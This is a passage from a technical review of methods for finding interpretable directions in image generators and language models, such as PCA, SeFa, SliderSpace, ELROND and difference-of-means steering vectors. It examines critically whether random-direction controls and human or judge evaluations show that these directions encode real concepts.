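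Ranking directions by variance also favours common features over rare but distinct ones. Suppose glasses shift some activation by 10 units, but only one face in a hundred has them. The variance due to glasses is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², or about 1. If lighting shifts another activation with a standard deviation of only 2, its variance is 4, so PCA ranks lighting first. A rare visual pattern that nobody has named could rank very low.

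SeFa, the method of *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), needs no sample images. The part of the generator that first receives the latent code multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, so a step n changes the result by An. SeFa chooses the steps of length 1 that make this change largest:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n\rVert = 1} \lVert A n\rVert^2$$

SeFa's solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, which can be calculated directly. *OptGAN* (2022) shows that this is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to latent vectors. SeFa therefore selects directions that have a large effect early in the generator, but that effect could be a single concept, a mixture of several, or damage to the image.

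### Where to search in a diffusion model

The obvious place to search a GAN for directions is its short input vector, since everything in the picture comes from it. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that "latent space" can mean several things in a diffusion model, including the compressed image, the prompt's embedding and the network's internal activations.

Many researchers searched for directions in the narrow middle of the U-Net, which they call h-space. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it holds 1,280 numbers at each point of an 8 × 8 grid, or 81,920 in all. Researchers edit an image by adding a direction to these numbers as it forms. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) ran PCA on h-space and also showed that adding the difference between two states can add a smile. Random directions of the same length changed little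 at low strength and quickly degraded the image at high strength, so a random direction would not produce a clean, visible change. However, connections that skip the middle layer carry some of the information around it, so a concept missing from h-space may still be present elsewhere in the network.

Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, searched the place where the prompt enters. They took about 100 unlabelled pictures of one kind, such as faces, and learned up to 100 vectors that stand in for a prompt. The effect of vector d_k on a noisy picture x_n is the change it makes to the predicted noise, compared with an empty prompt:

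$$\Delta\varepsilon_k^n = \varepsilon_\theta(x_n, d_k) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_n, \varnothing)$$

Training makes the effects of one vector on different pictures more alike, and the effects of different vectors on the same picture less alike. This objective is close to a formula for the first of the five tests, so finding that each direction has a consistent effect is weaker evidence than it would be without such training. A vector that added the same texture to every face would also score well.

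Dalva and Yanardag named the directions found by their method, NoiseCLR, themselves. They then checked five of them with CLIP, a model that scores how well images match captions. All five edits raised the score for their own label. But the "child" edit raised the lipstick score by 11.7 points, slightly more than the "lipstick" edit did (11.0), and lowered the "Indian" score by 37.7. Dalva and Yanardag attribute the effect on race to biases in Stable Diffusion. Fifty people also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether edits achieved a named change. They gave NoiseCLR 2.65, the best of five methods but below the middle of the scale. The study compared NoiseCLR only with other image-editing methods, so the ratings don't show how random directions would have done.

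### Letting another model choose the axes

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, begin with a prompt such as "picture of a monster". They generate about 5,000 images from different noise, convert them to CLIP vectors and run PCA on those. For each principal component v_i they then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the diffusion model, to minimise

$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$$

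where Δφ_i is the change that the adapter makes to the image's CLIP vector. The method rewards variation as CLIP measures it, and the user can turn each adapter up or down like a slider.

A slider isn't strictly a latent direction, because it alters the model's weights and changes its internal state only indirectly. It is also weaker evidence about the original model than a vector found in an unmodified one, since training may have produced part of the effect. The components come from the model's own images, but as encoded by CLIP, a separate model. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced CLIP with a face-recognition model, they found directions for facial appearance and age. The sliders mostly changed colour, texture and shape when they used the diffusion model's own output space instead. They acknowledge that CLIP may miss culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts, which are where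 one might hope to find unnamed concepts.

Skierś and colleagues criticise this dependence on CLIP. They moved the prompt's embedding in equal steps between pairs of concepts, such as from "person" to "old person", and tracked the resulting images in CLIP's space. The paths were far from straight, with the distance between their ends only 17% of their length. They conclude that the image generator and CLIP organise images differently. But successive steps had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and independent random jitter around a smooth path would give about −0.5. Much of the bending may therefore be noise in CLIP's measurements of very similar pictures. Such noise would still be a reason to be cautious about using CLIP to judge small changes.

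### Directions from the model's own variation

ELROND, the method that Skierś and colleagues propose, takes its signal from the diffusion model itself. The program generates 10,000 images from one prompt, say "A picture of a cat", and picks two of them. It adds noise to the first, has the model predict the clean image, and measures the squared difference between this prediction f and the second image z_j. It then computes how that difference would change if the embedding of the word "cat" changed:

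$$g = 2J^\top (f - z_j)$$

J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the word's embedding. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes differences between the two pictures that the word doesn't affect. If the pictures differ in the cat's fur and in an unrelated lamp, only the fur contributes. The program repeats this for 10,000 pairs and splits the resulting vectors into directions with either PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

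Skierś and colleagues tested the method on a small diffusion model whose true factors they knew. The model generated squares that varied only in colour (three dimensions), triangles that also varied in size (four), and circles that varied in colour, size and position (six). The method estimated the correct number of dimensions for squares and triangles, but eight rather than six for circles. For every shape, the directions it found covered at least 94% of the true subspace.

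This success applies to the subspace, not to the individual directions within it. In the size and blueness example, the true axes and the axes rotated by 45 degrees span the same plane, so a method could score perfectly here and still return only mixtures. The number of directions also depends on the method, so it cannot be read as the number of concepts the model has. In a large model, PCA found 77 directions for "cat", while a sparse autoencoder found 1,635. For "monster", making the autoencoder's dictionary 32 times larger raised the number of directions in use from 1,497 to 9,228.

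Moving along the two surplus dimensions for circles changed the picture six to nine times as much as moving the same distance in random directions, so these dimensions were not estimation errors. Skierś and colleagues argue that the model responds to inputs unlike any it received in training, which covered only a small part of its 64-dimensional input space. Alternatively, the extra directions might partly turn circles into squares or triangles, since the model's input also specified the kind of shape, which the count of six factors leaves out. However, the other two shapes had the same inputs and showed no surplus. If Skierś and colleagues are right, a direction can change the picture far more than random directions do and still correspond to nothing in the data.

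ELROND's directions also outperformed random ones in large models, but the search still returned some directions that did almost nothing and others that produced chaotic textures. A stricter control would use random vectors long enough to change the image as much as the chosen ones, then test whether their effects were equally consistent.

The automatic ratings of ELROND don't answer that question. The model Qwen2-VL rated the intended part of the picture as the main change in 97.7% of pairs for the autoencoder version and 94.0% for SliderSpace. It rated no pairs made with random directions. Ratings of single pairs can show that a change affected the cat and spared the background, but not that the same direction changes every cat in the same way.

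### A vocabulary built from people's descriptions

Schwettmann and colleagues put human descriptions at the centre of the search. They used a BigGAN trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and looked for directions that make limited but noticeable changes. The program starts with a random direction d and adjusts it to minimise

$$\lVert G_\ell(z + d, y) - G_\ell(z, y)\rVert^2$$

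where G_ℓ is the output of the generator's first ℓ layers and y is the class of scene. The direction must have length 1, so it can't shrink to nothing. It must also be perpendicular to the directions already chosen for later layers, which makes the set more varied. Holding one layer nearly still tends to confine the change to features at other levels of detail.

They made 20 such directions for each of 64 starting points, or 1,280 in all, and applied each one to images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market). Crowdworkers described the 5,120 resulting pairs of images in their own words, for instance "Snow is added and the sky is electric blue". After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

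A description usually mentions several changes, so the next step was to find a direction for each word. Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the direction behind "tall red building" is roughly the sum of directions for "tall", "red" and "building". They put the annotated directions in a matrix D and recorded in a matrix W which words appeared in which description. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises long vectors, then finds the word directions E:

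$$\min_E \lVert WE - D\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E\rVert^2, \qquad E = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top D$$

They set λ to 100. If a word appears alone in n descriptions, all of the same direction d, its vector is nd/(n + 100). This is half of d for a word used 100 times and about a hundredth of d for a word used once.

New crowdworkers tested the vocabulary. Each saw a starting image, a word and four altered versions of the image, and chose the one that matched the word. One version was made with the word's direction and the other three with directions for other words, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

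| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| New starting points, same class of scene | 66% |
| A class of scene not used to find the direction | 39% |
| Two concepts combined by averaging their directions | 44% |

The first result is good evidence that many of the directions repeat. The other three images are a useful control because they came from the same vocabulary. If the directions only damaged the picture, people couldn't match them to the right words. A simple classifier also distinguished the most common concepts from others 73 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

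Workers recognised some concepts much more often than others. Among the most common words, they recognised attributes 79% of the time, objects 64%, and geometry, such as angle or size, only 47%. All but one of those attributes concerned colour or light. For lakes, workers always recognised "blue" and "mountain", but for kitchens they recognised "angle" and "table" only 13% of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues report that 94% of concepts scored above the 25% expected by chance, but each concept received only 15 answers, and a concept that everyone guessed at would still score above 25% more than half the time.

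The drop to 39% in new classes shows how much a direction depends on its context. Brightening a kitchen may mean adding lamps, while brightening a cottage means adding sunlight. The paper describes workers as recognising concepts in new classes "a majority of the time", which the average doesn't support. Some directions did transfer well, however, including one that put snow on a medina although the training images of medinas had none.

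The combination test was stricter than the others because two of the three wrong answers contained one of the two concepts. When workers chose wrongly, they tended to pick one of these partly correct images.

### How much agreement proves

If a direction encodes a concept, different people should describe its effect in similar terms. Schwettmann and colleagues found almost as much agreement about random directions as about their own, in a comparison that also included 600 directions from GANSpace. They measured agreement in meaning with BERTScore, which relies on a language model, and shared wording with BLEU.

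| Directions | Distinct words | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by Schwettmann and colleagues | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |
| Random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |

The selected directions scored 0.393 for agreement, only 0.018 higher than random directions, so the score alone is not good evidence that people were recognising concepts. GANSpace, which many researchers treat as a source of interpretable directions, scored 0.032 lower than random directions. Random directions also ranked first on shared wording.

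Schwettmann and colleagues take the two measures to mean that people described their directions in more varied words but with more similar meanings. That may be right, and the larger vocabulary fits this interpretation. But the difference in BERTScore is small, and they give no margin of error for it.

Random directions probably do so well because people can agree about one pair of images even when the direction has no consistent effect on others. If ten people look at the same two kitchens, and the second is darker and has lost its window, most will mention the light or the window, whether or not the direction darkens any other kitchen. Random directions in this GAN also change many things at once, which gives people plenty to notice, and general words such as "darker" fit many of these directions. It would help to know how similar the descriptions of two unrelated directions are. If they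 also scored around 0.35, BERTScore would mostly be measuring the fact that everyone was describing scenes.

The recognition experiment is much stronger evidence than this kind of agreement, because workers had to find the same change in a picture the describers had never seen.

Neither experiment can reveal an unnamed concept. Suppose one direction gives every scene a quality that people see clearly but have no word for. One person might write "eerie", another "quiet" and a third "like a stage set". Their agreement score would be low even though all three saw the same thing. The regression would then split the direction between those words, each of which also describes other directions. Words that only one person used would drop out, because the vocabulary contains only words that people repeated. An unnamed concept could therefore appear only as a combination of named ones, or as the part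 of a direction that the words don't predict. Directions that the regression fits badly, even though people see a clear change, would be a sensible place to look for one.

### Useful variety is a different question

Gandikota and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare two grids of images. In the SliderSpace grids, each image used three sliders chosen at random from the 32 found for the prompt. When the other grid came from the unmodified model, people preferred the SliderSpace grid 72.4% of the time for diversity, 66.0% for usefulness and 68.1% for creativity.

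These results matter to someone who wants varied images, but they don't show whether the sliders encode coherent concepts, because nobody in the study judged an individual slider or whether its effect was consistent. The unmodified model was also easy to beat on diversity because it was a distilled model, a faster copy that tends to produce similar images for the same prompt. Sliders that each changed several unrelated things might also have made the grid more diverse. A comparison with random adapters could have tested this, but the study compared the sliders with other models and other ways of prompting instead.

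In a separate test on artistic styles, SliderSpace won 54% of comparisons on diversity against prompts that named real artists, close to a tie. Gandikota and colleagues note that their style directions may not correspond one-to-one to artists. A direction could represent an unnamed style or a blend of several known ones, and preference votes can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Skierś and colleagues ran a similar study in which 40 people preferred ELROND's images, for diversity and creativity, to those from SliderSpace, the distilled model and the model it was distilled from. Again, none of the images came from random directions. ELROND's separate control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary push of the same length would have added as much variety, but the participants still compared collections of images rather than directions.

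Both methods also make it easy to name a direction after finding it. Gandikota and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet label their sliders from pairs of images, and they report that the labels were sometimes wrong. The model labeled one slider "Black Lab Technician", though the pictures could equally have shown a scientist.

### Starting from words

*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) computes each vector from a prompt, so nobody has to label it afterwards. It adds an adapter that makes Stable Diffusion predict the finished image in a single denoising step, then records the h-space activations that the prompt produces in that step. The difference between the vectors for "a portrait of a woman" and "a portrait of a man", for example, can be named from the two prompts.

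Zeng and colleagues checked the vectors against the model's output. For each of ten professions, they measured whether the vector for a neutral prompt was closer to the male or the female version, then used CLIP to classify the people in images from the neutral prompts. Teachers had almost no male bias in h-space, and 58% of their pictures showed women. Pilots had the strongest male bias, and under 2% of their pictures showed women. Between these extremes, the relation was loose. The vector for "doctor" leaned further toward the male version than the one for "chef", yet 45% of doctors appeared as women and only 12% of chefs. CLIP agreed with human labels on 96% of 1,800 images, so the automatic check is reasonably sound. Replacing "female" and "male" with other markers of gender, such as pronouns or first names, gave similar patterns, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.92. These checks compare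 named prompts with each other, and Zeng and colleagues describe no accompanying random-direction control or study of human viewers.

SCALEX can also find patterns that nobody specified in advance. Zeng and colleagues computed vectors for 24,700 captions of food photographs and used a program to group similar vectors. Most groups were the expected soups, pies and sandwiches, but the dishes in one group had nothing in common except a square plate. Another group had rectangular plates. Adding the average vector of the square-plate group to new images produced food on square plates, and subtracting it removed those plates.

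Nobody was looking for this pattern, and it has a consistent effect in both directions. Most of the searches have not shown as much for any of their results. The captions may partly explain it, though, because descriptions that mention a square plate share words before they reach the image model. Grouping the same captions by their text embeddings would show how much the image model added. Every vector in SCALEX also begins as a sentence, so a visual pattern that no caption mentions has no obvious way to form a group.

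## Chosen and random perturbations in language models

Most steering vectors in language models come from contrasting texts, much as the vectors in SCALEX come from contrasting prompts. Researchers choose these texts with a concept in mind, so they may treat any change of the expected kind as proof that the vector encodes that concept. A random-direction control shows how much change an arbitrary vector of the same length causes. Experiments on whether a model can detect an injected vector need the same control.

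### Vectors from contrasting texts

The usual method is the difference of means. An experimenter runs the model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, records the internal states at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{a \in A^+} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|A^-|}\sum_{a \in A^-} a$$

A⁺ and A⁻ are the two sets of states. Suppose two formal sentences give the states (3, 4) and (5, 2), and two casual ones give (1, 4) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 3), so v is (3, 0). The second number varies from sentence to sentence, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels out.

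Any other consistent difference between the sets also stays in the vector, so if the formal sentences are longer, v partly encodes length. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average state for general instructions from the average for biomedical research questions. They used the resulting vector to steer two models on 128 unrelated instructions and had a judge model name the most prominent new concept in each reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, these concepts included immune signalling, mouse models, the origins of disease and an increase in fuel consumption from heavy traffic.

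They then paired each biomedical state with the most similar general one and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. One of the resulting directions mostly produced text about cell signalling and gene regulation, and another produced text about medical treatments. The average similarity between the judge's names was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference of means, depending on the model and layer, and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separated directions, where 1 means identical.

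The low similarity doesn't prove that the original vector mixed unrelated concepts, because biomedical research is a broad topic and a judge that names one thing per reply will pick different parts of it. Hiramatsu and colleagues had also discarded separated directions that were irrelevant, redundant or hard to describe. They put randomly chosen differences between single pairs of states through the same filter and found that filtering explained part of the improvement, but the autoencoder still did better in most settings.

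### Random vectors in GPT-2-XL

In 2023, Turner and colleagues compared a steering vector for GPT-2-XL, made from the words "Anger" and "Calm", with a random vector drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to the same length. Adding the random vector made little visible difference to the text. A random vector ten times as long noticeably shifted the output, but the text remained about as coherent as before. They concluded that GPT-2-XL is fairly resistant to random perturbation and that steering vectors work because they contain directions the model uses.

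The anger vector was still effective at ten times its original length, and the text surprisingly stayed coherent. Turner and colleagues estimate that the vector was then nearly ten times as long as the state it was added to, so it made up about 90% of the perturbed state. One likely reason for the coherence is that they perturbed only the first few tokens of the prompt. The model could still use the states of later tokens, including those it had just generated, which the vector had not directly altered.

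Turner and colleagues also measured how much each vector changed the probabilities of the next token. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed them less than the random vector did. They interpret this as a sign of a more targeted effect, which is plausible, since a vector can make text angry by raising the probability of a few words. The size of a change is therefore poor evidence that a vector encodes a concept, because a meaningless vector can change many probabilities slightly without producing anything a reader would notice.

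### Choosing a fair control

The random vectors in that experiment were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. Real states vary more in some directions than in others. If the states of a model with 1,600 dimensions varied in only 100 of them, an isotropic vector would have on average a sixteenth of its squared length in those 100 dimensions, or about a quarter of its length. A difference between real states would lie entirely within those dimensions, so it might outperform the isotropic vector merely because it moves the state in directions where states ordinarily vary, whatever concept it encoded.

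In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared five kinds of control in the smallest GPT-2. They added vectors of increasing length to the residual stream over about 2 million tokens of web text. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the model's original and perturbed predictions, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different.

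| Control | How to make the direction | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw every coordinate independently | Weaker than either mixture |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Draw two artificial states with the average and spread of real ones, and subtract | Stronger than isotropic |
| Real mixture | Subtract one real state from another | About the same as the covariance-matched mixture |
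| Covariance-matched difference | Subtract the current state from an artificial one | Stronger than the covariance-matched mixture |
| Real difference | Subtract the current state from another real one | Stronger than the real mixture and the covariance-matched difference |

The two "difference" controls have an unfair advantage. Moving the current state x a fraction t of the way toward another state x′ gives

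$$x + t(x' - x) = (1 - t)\,x + t\,x'$$

so the step erases the current state as it adds the other one, and at t = 1 nothing of the original is left. A steering vector needn't erase anything. The mixtures avoid the problem because they are made from two states other than x. Earlier work had found that steps toward real states affected predictions more than steps toward artificial ones, which suggested that real states contain something special. With the current state no longer subtracted, that gap almost vanished.

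The choice of control can change an experiment's conclusion. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions from every sparse autoencoder they tested moved the predictions more than isotropic vectors did. Compared with the covariance-matched mixture, directions from some autoencoders moved the predictions more and those from others moved them less, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

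However, a mixture of real states still carries meaning. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the difference between two states is an arbitrary combination of concepts, some added and some removed. A direction can encode a single concept and still change the predictions no more than such a combination does. An isotropic control is therefore better for testing whether a direction has more effect than noise, and a mixture is better for testing whether it has more effect than an arbitrary combination of concepts the model represents.

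Perturbation vectors in GPT-2 typically had little effect up to a certain length, after which the effect rose steadily. Two directions compared below that length may both seem to have little effect, even if their effects differ greatly beyond it.

More recent experiments usually score the text for the target concept instead of measuring the overall change. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector intended to make Gemma-2-9B explain things by analogy raised an analogy score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at 3.22. The random vectors may have changed the text in ways the score doesn't measure, so the unchanged score shows only that they didn't produce better analogies.

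Random vectors can sometimes produce the same kind of change as vectors chosen to represent a concept. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tested vectors that switch a model between Chinese and English. The chosen vectors controlled the language better than random vectors in every comparison, but random vectors also pushed some of the larger Qwen models substantially toward English. English may be a fallback output for these models. If so, switching a model from Chinese to English is weaker evidence for a language direction than switching it from English to Chinese, and experimenters should compare both results with how readily random vectors change the model's language.

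### Fifty random directions per layer

These scores can only detect a concept that the experimenter chose in advance. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied which sparse autoencoder features separate Gemma-3-4B's default assistant voice from the characters it plays and the characters in its stories. They also ran 150 random directions through the steering tests they had used for those features, to find out what random directions do when nobody has specified a target.

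For each direction, they used twelve prompts: four about the assistant's identity, four that assigned the model a character to play, and four that asked for a story. They steered the model forward and backward on every prompt and generated three outputs each way, for a total of 72 outputs in six groups of twelve. They applied large steps, twice the feature's highest recorded activation, to every token.

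A judge model compared these outputs with 36 unsteered ones, described the most coherent change, and marked the outputs that showed it. A direction passed the consistency gate if at least ten of the twelve outputs in each of at least two groups showed the change. The researchers then sorted the directions by hand, labelling a direction "indistinct" if its effect was too weak or varied too much between groups.

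For the control, they drew 50 isotropic directions at each of three layers and gave them lengths typical of the real features.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed the gate | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| Passing random directions with no clear single effect | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Selected features with no clear single effect | 26% | 26% | 21% |

Passing the gate is weak evidence that a direction encodes a concept, since most random directions also passed at two of the three layers. A judge looking for the most coherent change among 72 strongly steered texts will usually find something, and the change had to recur in only two groups. Requiring a similar effect in most groups separated the features from the random directions much better.

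Going by the percentages, 21 of the 150 random directions met even that standard. Eleven of them changed the structure of the text, such as its paragraphs or punctuation, and most of the others changed its mood, with labels such as "melancholic" and "atmospheric". Two introduced a theme, labelled "Burdens" and "Simplification". Someone who had found only the "Burdens" direction, and had seen consistent outputs from several kinds of prompt, could reasonably have reported that the model has a direction for burdens. At this rate, someone who tried a hundred random directions would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one theme, although this estimate is rough because it is based on two cases.

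The control is much more reassuring about the specific features that Danilov and colleagues cared about. Some of these features made a character stop to comment on its role the way an assistant would, or keep offering help. No random direction did anything similar at any layer. Only one of the 86 random directions that passed the gate made the writing more literary, compared with 15 to 25% of the selected features.

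However, the features were filtered before steering, while the random directions were not. Danilov and colleagues kept only features that were active in a large share of the samples, differed between the assistant, the characters and the stories, and, where the researchers could test this, stayed active when the prompts were reworded. Together with the gate, these criteria reduced more than 11,000 features at layer 9 to 108. The comparison therefore shows only that the selected features differ from noise. Steering with unfiltered features as well would show how much of the gap comes from the selection. Even after this selection, features at layer 9 were no more likely than random directions to introduce a theme (2% against 3%).

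The judge seems accurate. On a sample of 191 outputs, it agreed with a human annotator 92% of the time after weighting. But the annotator read the judge's description of each effect before looking for it, so the agreement shows that the outputs fit the descriptions, not that a person would have described the effects the same way independently.

Danilov and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the internal state along a line from the assistant to the characters. Here they used randomly chosen features as the control, which avoids the weaknesses of isotropic vectors. A feature can produce some movement just by pointing partly along that line, so they used 40 random features to estimate the movement expected for a given overlap and subtracted it. For the features that switched between literary and assistant-like writing, the remaining movement was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of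 the control. The lower end is unimpressive, especially since it comes from whichever layer showed the largest effect.

### Random directions with a learned strength

All of these experiments apply one fixed strength to every state. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the state:

$$\tilde h = h + (c \cdot [h, 1])\, d$$

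Here d is a fixed direction, and c is a list of weights, one for each number in the state h. The steering strength is the weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Hsu and colleagues learned c from ten examples of the desired behaviour, with a separate c and d at each layer. They tested four models on eleven tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and changes of sentiment.

| Average accuracy | Random direction, fixed strength | Random direction, learned strength | Probe direction, fixed strength | Probe direction, learned strength |
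|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 72.4% | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.6% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 63.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.9% | 46.5% | 51.3% | 58.9% |

Random directions scored 1.8 to 2.6 times as high with learned strengths as they had before, and in Qwen they outscored directions from trained probes applied at a fixed strength. Even changing a single coordinate of the state at each layer worked about as well as a random direction.

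The information about arithmetic or translation is in c, which contains about 131,000 learned numbers across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and not in the random directions. Suppose two states are (3, 4) and (1, 6), and the weights are 1 and −0.5 with no constant. The strengths are then 1 and −2, so the program pushes the first state forward along d and the second backward. The training examples determine which states move which way, and d only carries the result to later layers. Successful steering is therefore evidence about a direction only if the strength doesn't depend on what the model is processing.

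Hsu and colleagues also used the directions as detectors, by measuring how far ordinary states point along them. Averaged over layers, probe directions detected the target concepts with 93 to 97% accuracy and random directions with 66 to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports using activity on ordinary data as a separate test from steering. But random directions averaged 87 to 95% when each was measured at its best layer for each task. A researcher who searches many layers for a direction's best one therefore needs to do the same for the random directions.

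### Vectors optimised for a large effect

Starting from contrasting texts can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to contrast. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 research post, describes a search with no target. It looks for a vector θ of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the states at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the program solves

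$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\; \sum_t \lVert h_t(\theta) - h_t(0) \rVert^p$$

where h_t(θ) is the later state at token t with the vector added, h_t(0) is the same state without it, and p controls how much the largest changes count. The search settles on different vectors from different random starts, and it can also force each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

For most examples, the vectors gave varied but fluent text at an intermediate "Goldilocks" length R, although the post's author had expected small values of R to do nothing and large ones to produce gibberish. Random vectors of that intermediate length led at most to uninteresting rephrasings of the ordinary reply. The author argues that a vector with an abnormally large effect for its length must point along something that later layers use.

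The best support is an experiment in which the author trained vectors on a single arithmetic prompt in a small model, Qwen-1.8B. One vector made the model work through problems step by step. With that vector, accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. Damage to the model could hardly have caused this gain, and because the problems were new, it shows that the vector did more than fit its training prompt.

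Such vectors are the exception. In one set of 32 trained on a larger model, most only rephrased the usual reply, and the author picked out four as interesting. A large effect also doesn't show that a vector is useful to the model, since *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* found directions with large effects that differ erratically between inputs. Comparing a vector with a few random ones is too lenient a test, because the search has in effect tried a great many vectors and kept the most disruptive. The arithmetic vector stands out because its effect carried over to new inputs. A vector with an equally reliable effect that nobody could name would be a good candidate for an unnamed concept, and this kind of search could in principle find one.

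### Dose

Strengthening a concept with these methods makes the text less fluent, partly because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a state. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested which of the two carries information about concepts, using seven language models and four datasets. Probes given only the direction of each state did almost as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

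Adding a perpendicular vector r times as long as the state turns the state by an angle whose tangent is r and multiplies its length by √(1 + r²). With r = 1, the state turns by 45 degrees and becomes 1.4 times as long. With r = 2, it turns by only 18 degrees more but becomes 2.2 times as long. Each further increase in strength therefore adds less of the rotation that expresses the concept and more unwanted length. The paper cautions that length still matters during steering, so always restoring the original length isn't necessarily the best remedy.

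### Returning a state to the data manifold

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to repair steered states by learning what ordinary states look like. They trained a diffusion model on a billion residual-stream states from Llama models. The model works like an image generator but produces internal states.

Repairing a steered state starts with rescaling it to the units the diffusion model uses. The rescaled state is blended half and half with random noise, which the diffusion model then removes in 20 steps. The noise hides fine detail, including whatever made the state abnormal, and the diffusion model fills in detail typical of real states. Ideally, the concept is coarse enough to survive the noise. More noise would correct the state more thoroughly but preserve less of the concept.

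The diffusion model has learned the manifold well, though not perfectly. The distance between its generated states and real states from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real states and 1.99 between real states and those rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder.

Luo and colleagues steered a larger Llama model with 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features and had a judge model score the text for fluency and for the concept in each feature's description. With the repair, the text expressed more of the concept at the same level of fluency. When they steered with a feature for scientific testing, the model kept repeating "the determination of the method for" without the repair, but wrote a grammatical sentence about official testing methods with it. The repair also helped with personality traits and positive sentiment, mainly when the steering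 vector was longer than the average state. Strong steering could still harm fluency even with the repair. For one trait, the repair allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency score, but that score was only 34 out of 100.

Luo and colleagues intervened on the states and the text improved, which is more direct evidence that leaving the manifold damages output than the validity-decay curves of Xu and colleagues. The intervention also suggests a way to separate concepts from damage. A strange effect that disappears when the state returns to the manifold probably depended on the state being abnormal, while one that survives is at least compatible with states the model ordinarily has.

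Neither result would be conclusive. A diffusion model trained on ordinary web text favours common states, so it could replace a rare concept with a more familiar one. It could also turn the effect of a meaningless vector into fluent text about some topic, which is easier to mistake for a concept than gibberish is. Repairing randomly steered states in the same way would show how often that happens. The diffusion model also treats each token separately, so it can't detect when a sequence of individually normal states makes no sense as a whole.

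### Why steering fails on many prompts

Even a well-chosen vector at a sensible strength may work on one prompt and have the opposite effect on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines this with 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each set, the thesis builds a difference-of-means vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 250 questions, each paired once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the other answer. It then tests the vector on 500 new questions. The thesis measures success by how much steering raises the logit of the matching answer relative to that of the other answer, and calls a question "anti-steerable" if steering lowers this difference.

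An average can hide these reversals. A vector that helps on 70% of questions and does as much harm on each of the other 30% has a positive average effect, but it doesn't meet the requirement that a direction should change the same thing in many different outputs. Results of steering experiments should therefore include the share of reversals along with the average.

Two measurements made before any steering predict how well a vector will work. One is how closely the differences for individual questions agree with their average, which is the vector. If two questions have the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), the average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. The differences (2, 8) and (2, −8) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with it, so the vector describes neither question well. Across the 36 sets, those with closer agreement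 tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals.

The other is how well the vector separates the two kinds of state. The thesis measures how far each state lies along the vector and computes

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for matching and non-matching answers, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering worked better for the sets with a higher d′.

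The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Curved representations, such as the circle of weekdays, would have this effect. But the model might also not represent the behaviour as one concept. Questions that people group under one personality trait may draw on several unrelated concepts, each well represented by its own direction, and the average of those directions would then represent none of them. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations, and they come from one model and one question format.

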